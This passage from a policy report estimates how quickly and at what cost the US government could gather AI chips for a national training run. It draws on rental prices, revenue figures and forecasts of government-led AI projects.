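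By late November, rental chips seemed much easier to get. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* reports a sudden oversupply, and The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* cites brokers who say some startups had rented more than they could use. In the newsletter post *AI: SpaceX, the First Canary in the AI Chip Rental Mine*, technology commentator Parekh (2026) describes Anthropic returning chips and SpaceX cutting its rental price for Nvidia's Blackwell chips by 29%, from $15.50 to about $11. Parekh also expects new US limits on Chinese firms' use of Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia to free more capacity for American labs.

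If the spare capacity lasts, a government could rent some of the servers it needs for a divided run without displacing existing customers. Spare servers are less useful for pretraining, which needs a whole campus, because those held by startups are likely to be in small blocks at many sites. Displaced customers can't count on buying replacements. Ferreira (2026) reports in *AI server makers hike prices up to 45%* that server makers have been raising prices by up to 45% months after signing contracts, and that a memory shortage has tripled the cost of some machines.

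Two sets of figures give a rough rental value for the chips. Anthropic's deal with SpaceX covers about 325,000 chips, or roughly 560,000 H100-equivalents if the Colossus 2 part consists of GB200s. The deal is worth up to $15 billion a year, or up to about $27,000 per H100-equivalent. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, which would be about $13,000 per H100-equivalent if its fleet quadrupled during the year. At these rates, 4 million H100-equivalents for 100 days would be worth roughly $14–30 billion.

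Users would lose more than the chips' rent, because what the chips produce sells for more than that. Anthropic's revenue was approaching $45 billion a year in May, while its spending on computing was reportedly about to reach $6 billion a quarter. If half of that spending went to serving customers, as at OpenAI, each dollar spent serving them brought in nearly four dollars of revenue. If half of the 4 million chips were serving customers at that ratio, losing them for 100 days would cost about $27–55 billion in sales, or 0.1–0.2% of a year's American GDP. This estimate leaves out the value customers get beyond what they pay, which makes it too low, but it also counts sales to customers who could switch to another supplier as lost, which makes it too high.

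Four million chips are 9–14% of the 29–43 million H100-equivalents that the United States may now have. If capacity grows 3.3-fold a year, taking them away would set the country's capacity back by four to six weeks. Using one campus of 300,000 chips would set it back by two or three days.

Counting chips by their arithmetic speed may understate the harm to customers. Capacity for agentic inference, in which models carry out long tasks for users, grew 4.6-fold in a year while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold, according to Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*. This suggests that newer machines serve far more users than their arithmetic speed implies. A lab would also want these machines most for training, so a government that took them would remove a larger share of the country's capacity to serve AI users than of its raw computing power.

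A priority run might avoid most of these losses by displacing research instead. Larsen and Dean give a hypothetical example of a lab that uses 64% of its computing to make its models more capable and 19% to serve customers. Such a lab could give half of its machines to a government run without taking any computing from its customers, but it would have to postpone most of its own experiments.

### Outside forecasts

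Published forecasts mostly concern whether the US government will take charge of AI development, not how fast it could. The most careful comes from a three-hour workshop that Anderson-Samways and Delaney describe in *The US Government’s Role in Advanced AI Development*. Six professional forecasters and five experts on US AI policy gave a 34% chance that a government-led project would build the first AI system able to speed up AI research tenfold, assuming that system is built in the United States by 2035. Their average 90% confidence interval ran from 11% to 61%.

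A project counted as government-led only if it let the government decide when training starts and stops and acquire the finished model. A priority run under a strong contract could meet both conditions. The participants divided the 34% among five kinds of project.

| Kind of project | Probability | Nearest form of national run |
|---|---|---|
| A government-led consortium of labs | 14% | Divided or linked run |
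| A single private contractor | 9% | Priority run |
| A government laboratory | 4% | None of the three |
| Nationalizing a company partway through | 4% | Priority run against resistance |
| Legal compulsion of a company | 3% | Priority run against resistance |

Cooperation with companies accounts for 23 of the 34 percentage points and coercion for only 7, which supports assuming willing companies in the middle estimates of lead time. *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* attributes the gap to the government's preference for less coercive options that let it draw on private talent. Speed could matter because, according to the paper, AI may advance so quickly, and attract so little attention at the crucial point, that the government acts too late to launch a successful project.

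Before the discussion, the participants saw a list of 35 past American innovations. The government had led 78% of the megaprojects but only 23% of earlier AI developments, so the forecast depends heavily on which group a future system resembles. The discussion barely changed anyone's estimate.

On the forecasting platform Metaculus, 82 people gave a 20% chance that the US government would take control of an American AI company or project before 2029 (*Will the US government take control of any US AI company*, 2025). A takeover could count even if the government pooled no chips.

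Another question on the same platform, *When (if ever) will a Manhattan/Apollo project toward AGI be launched?*, had a median answer of May 2028 in December 2024. By July 2026 the median was 19 February 2028, and the middle half of the forecasts ranged from July 2026 to July 2033. If a government announced its decision on 19 February 2028, a priority run would start in late March and a linked run in mid-July, under the middle estimates.

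Play-money markets give weaker evidence. In January 2025, one gave a 35% chance to a *"Manhattan Project" for AGI before 2029* that matched Aschenbrenner's prediction. In April 2026, Manifold's *Will the US government functionally seize control of Anthropic by EOY2027?* stood at 14%, but almost nobody had traded on it.

Written scenarios come closer to a forecast of lead time. The month-long transfer in *AI 2027* is close to the low estimate of five weeks for a divided run. Other writers doubt that there would be a single transfer. *Soft Nationalization: How the USG Will Control AI Labs*, a LessWrong post, considers many separate steps by which the government could gain control, and its discussion stresses that controlling frontier AI differs from owning it. A government that moved step by step might already have contracts, inspectors and cleared staff in the labs when it decided on a national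 run, and its lead time would then be closer to the weeks estimated for a prepared government.
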